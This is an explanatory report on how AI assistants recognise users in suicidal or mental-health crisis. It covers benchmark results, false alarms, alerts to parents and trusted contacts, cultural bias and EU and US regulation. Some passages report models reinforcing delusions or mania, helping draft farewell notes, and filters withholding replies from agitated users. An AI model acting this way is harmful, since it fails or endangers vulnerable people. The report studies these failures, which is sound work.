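Across all the models, help fell short in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis. The help was usually incomplete rather than absent. In 94.5% of the 200 such cases the researchers examined, the model offered some route to human help during the conversation. The remaining 5.5% would amount to about 2% of all conversations with full recognition.

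The models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 conversations, about 68% of those where the gap could be measured. Some of the apparent misses may reflect an unclear standard, because clinicians agreed on only 75.1% of the recognition criteria. Rein and colleagues think they disagreed mainly because the guidelines didn't specify whether a reply must name the distress or may just act on it. A user from a community where mental illness carries shame might prefer an assistant that asks about sleep and family before using the word "suicidal", but such a reply would fail under a strict reading of the criteria.

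One result suggests that some safety filters respond more to a user's manner than to the danger the user is in. A model's hosting service returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern of distress, but in 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to agitation by withholding replies. If so, people whose ordinary style sounds agitated to outsiders might go without a reply more often, although nobody has tested the filter on different communities.

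DistressBench could not have detected such a difference because all its conversations are in English and its criteria assume crisis services in the United States. Rein and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safety elsewhere. The 38 conversations they classify as a "cultural/spiritual crisis" vary what the user is upset about rather than how people from different cultures write.

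Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models on suicide risk in longer exchanges, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that most models handled explicit risk fairly well but struggled with subtler signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where users may present a symptom as discipline or fitness. Leading AI developers pay Mpathic for advice on such conversations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its findings agree with those of other tests.

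Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran the largest of these evaluations. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with clinicians. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

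The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the writing was about the user, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. A reply could give this help while also urging the user to seek support, according to Axios. A test based only on whether a reply included a helpline number would count such a reply as safe.

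Transluce found that, apart from their resource banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same developers' models without the app. The lack of published error rates for the classifiers that trigger these banners therefore matters more, because if a classifier misses an Arabic speaker's distress, the rest of the app may add little protection.

Transluce's announcement describes comparisons between developers, versions and configurations, but none between languages or cultures. Axios reports no such cross-cultural or cross-language comparisons by Mpathic either. Transluce's method would suit them because it can repeat a conversation with the same simulated user and change only how openly that user expresses distress. But a language model would write the user's messages, so people from each community would have to check them for stereotypes.

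### What happens after a false alarm

The mildest consequence of a false alarm is an unwanted message. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the crisis banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. Using or ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines. The company would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who needs it.

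Some communities may see these banners more often than others. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden as a sign of suicide risk, with the example "These days I think I am a burden on society". A polite apology for being a burden could resemble this. The primer also lists increased use of personal pronouns, yet frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in White Americans' posts but not in Black Americans'. A detector that relied on such cues could make more mistakes with some groups, but neither company has published the data needed to check.

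A false alarm can also change the response a user gets. OpenAI has begun to reroute sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This is probably harmless if the second model answers just as well, but it would be more frustrating if someone who wanted help with a poem about grief instead received repeated suggestions to call a helpline.

Alerts to other people are more serious. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a system that detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small trained team reviews the case, and if there are signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents unless they have opted out. OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, but considers this better than staying silent.

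In May 2026, the company extended alerts to adults who choose to take part. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how the feature works:

1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation.
3. Trained reviewers examine the case, with a target of under one hour.
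4. If they also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice that self-harm came up, without quoting the conversation.

Human review should stop many false alarms, especially if the reviewers know the user's language and idioms. OpenAI doesn't report which languages its reviewers read or where they come from. A reviewer who doesn't know that an Iranian's first "no" may be a courtesy, or that a Puerto Rican's *ataque de nervios* may have brought relief, could repeat the system's mistake. Reviewers see only the cases the automated system flags, so they can't help a user whose indirect message it missed.

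Published sources give less detail about police contact than about any other consequence. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to protect users' privacy. CBS News reported that the company later began working out when to involve the police or other emergency services if a teenager is in imminent danger and no parent can be reached. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that calling the authorities in such a case might be "very reasonable". ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* noted that the company had not yet decided what the threshold would be or which authorities it would call. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

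OpenAI handles threats to others differently. It sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. A system that mistook blunt or profane language for hostility could send more conversations from some communities to review. But OpenAI's description covers plans to harm someone, not anger alone, and no published case appears to involve such a cultural misunderstanding.

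### When no help comes

The better-documented harms involve users who never got help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American who died by suicide. She had told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, but she confided her suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot. She put those thoughts into words, so the chatbot didn't need to infer them from her tone. The case shows that an assistant's recognition of distress may achieve little if nobody else learns of it.

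OpenAI later created Trusted Contact, which could protect only people who had set it up. When NPR reporters looked into the feature for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a new user saw no mention of it in the app, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave NPR no numbers.

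Alerts to parents can fail too. Chakarian (2026) covered a report of such failures in the *Los Angeles Times* article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. By contrast, Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* found that two apps for schools, Alongside and Sonar, had a real person on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis. A service with information about a user's school and guardian can respond this way far more easily than a general assistant with users worldwide.

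Chatbots may be especially likely to miss distress when people express it through physical symptoms. Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots with conversations typical of teenagers and found that they often settled on medical explanations when the signs pointed to a psychiatric emergency. A depressed user who writes about headaches and insomnia could receive sensible remedies but no question about mood. Because clinicians describe cultural differences in how people express distress, this could plausibly lead to unequal help across cultures, but the tests didn't compare them.

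The documented cases show that assistants and their alerts can fail people in crisis, but not that cultural bias caused any of those failures. Most of the published cases and lawsuits come from the United States, partly because American courts and newspapers have examined the problem more closely, so the lack of documented cases elsewhere is only weak evidence that the products work well there.

### Why the same flag has different consequences

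A classifier could have identical error rates in two countries and still do more good in one of them. Suppose that acting on a correct flag brings a benefit B and acting on a false one carries a cost C. Acting on flags does more good than harm on average when:

precision × B > (1 − precision) × C

The share of correct flags must therefore be higher than C ÷ (B + C). The values in the table are invented for illustration.

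| Response to a flag | Benefit if correct | Cost if false | Share of flags that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner with a helpline that answers | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Banner with a helpline that seldom answers | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Alert to a supportive relative | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Alert where mental illness brings shame on the family | 10 | 10 | 50% |

In the earlier example of an accurate classifier, 21% of flags were correct for the reference group and 7% for the blunt group. With these values, a banner with a working helpline would be worthwhile for both groups. An alert to a supportive relative would barely be worthwhile for the reference group and would do more harm than good for the blunt group.

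Helplines are the most visible difference between countries. The banner in Claude uses a directory from the company ThroughLine that covers more than 170 countries. In August 2025, ChatGPT referred Americans to the 988 line, British users to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory. OpenAI had begun localising its resources in the United States and Europe and planned to do the same elsewhere. By May 2026, it described localised helplines as part of ChatGPT.

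People who call a helpline listed in a directory may get no answer, or may reach someone who doesn't speak their language. Anthropic selects helplines by the user's location, so a Bengali speaker in Italy might see a line staffed by Italian speakers. Claude's banner can also point to a digital safety plan, in which people write down their warning signs and ways of coping. Anthropic lists nine languages for it: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. More are planned, but the list doesn't yet include Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the World Health Organization's estimate that 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many people speak languages outside that list.

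Stigma affects how other people react when they find out. Adults choose their own trusted contact and can avoid a relative who would react badly, but teenagers cannot avoid a parent who controls the linked account. One parent notified that "self-harm came up" may ask gently what is wrong, while another might take away the phone or hide the matter from the neighbours. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. They may be reluctant to nominate anyone. This reluctance could be stronger where families expect people to keep such troubles private, though no published figures compare adoption between countries.

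Criminal law can make even a correct flag harmful. In 2023, the World Health Organization counted at least 23 countries where suicide or attempted suicide was still a crime. Ghana and Malaysia decriminalised attempted suicide that year, and Kenya's High Court struck down the country's ban in January 2025. Where such a law remains, a relative who calls an ambulance may also bring the police, and a saved conversation about an attempt could become evidence. In the formula, B can then be negative, because the alert hurts the person it was supposed to protect. Even a perfectly accurate detector would not justify automatic reports to the police in that situation.

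These risks are plausible but have not been documented for AI assistants. More is known about police responses to mental health crises in general. Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns from people who have experienced suicidal crises about "active rescue", in which emergency services intervene without the person's consent. The danger is greater for minority groups that face more police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and they might avoid assistants for the same reason if companies began to call the police.

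### European law covers the voice but not plain text

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The definition therefore covers a system that infers anger from pitch and loudness. The European Commission confirmed in its February 2025 guidelines that analysing the sentiment of written text, such as a typed message, falls outside the definition. However, it treats typing rhythm as biometric, so a system that inferred stress from how someone types would be covered.

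The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, express doubt about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. Research on politeness and idioms of distress shows that the same concern applies to text, but the Act's rules depend on the kind of data.

| Rule on emotion recognition | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
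| Ban in workplaces and educational institutions | No use there, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Duty to give notice | Organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it | August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Risk management, human oversight and suitable training data | December 2027 |

An amendment postponed the third date, originally August 2026. These rules will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and account for the places and settings in which people will use the system. A company that trained a voice model on German actors and sold it in Indonesia would not fall under the Act unless the system or its output was also used in the EU. If it sold the model in Portugal, it would have to consider whether the recordings suited Portuguese speakers.

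Under this definition, the ban would apply to an AI tutor in a Lyon school that estimates pupils' frustration from their voices. Oddly, it wouldn't apply if the tutor read only their typed answers, even if the text model misjudged pupils from some backgrounds more often. The medical and safety exception is also narrow. According to the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover general monitoring for burnout or depression at work or in education.

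Voice assistants for the public are harder to classify. One that transcribes speech and analyses only the words seems to fall outside the definition. One that processes the sound might also fall outside it if it responds to tone but isn't intended to infer emotion, since the definition refers to a system's purpose. A company that advertised its assistant's ability to detect distress in a user's voice would find it difficult to deny that purpose, and would have to tell users about it.

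EU data protection law gives special protection to information about a person's health, which can include a text classifier's inference that someone is suicidal. It limits how companies may use that information, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or require companies to publish separate results for each language.

### Crisis protocols and industry guidance

Some American states regulate what chatbots do when a user is in danger. In *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from an app company, Moen (2026) counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires providers of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service.

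California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, so it is debatable whether general assistants are covered.

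Both laws give companies a reason to detect distress, but neither requires them to compare error rates between languages or cultures. California's referral counts won't provide that comparison, because they include false alarms and leave out anyone the system missed.

Other governments may go further. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would require a human to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide, and the provider to contact a guardian or another designated person. This would get some users help quickly, but a false alarm would do much more harm than one that only displayed a banner. The rules would also do little for people who only hint at suicide.

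The industry has no common standard yet. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices to look for shared practices. The workshop's primer focuses on English and the United States. Saltz and Leibowicz acknowledge that adapting its advice for other populations will need broader linguistic and cultural input.

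Some of their advice would nonetheless reduce the harm from misreadings. They argue that ending a conversation and displaying a phone number may not be adequate support. They also note that clinicians debate whether to assign risk levels at all, because people move in and out of crisis, sometimes within one conversation. Someone labeled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and someone labeled "high-risk" may no longer be in acute distress and could be harmed by unnecessary treatment.

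One participant suggested that assistants could act as "gatekeepers", like members of the public who learn to ask people about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. This approach relies less on tone, because the assistant asks about suicidal thoughts before it decides what to do. However, the standard questions are very direct. "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" may relieve some users but insult others, so a developer would need to learn from local clinicians how people in each country ask about suicide.
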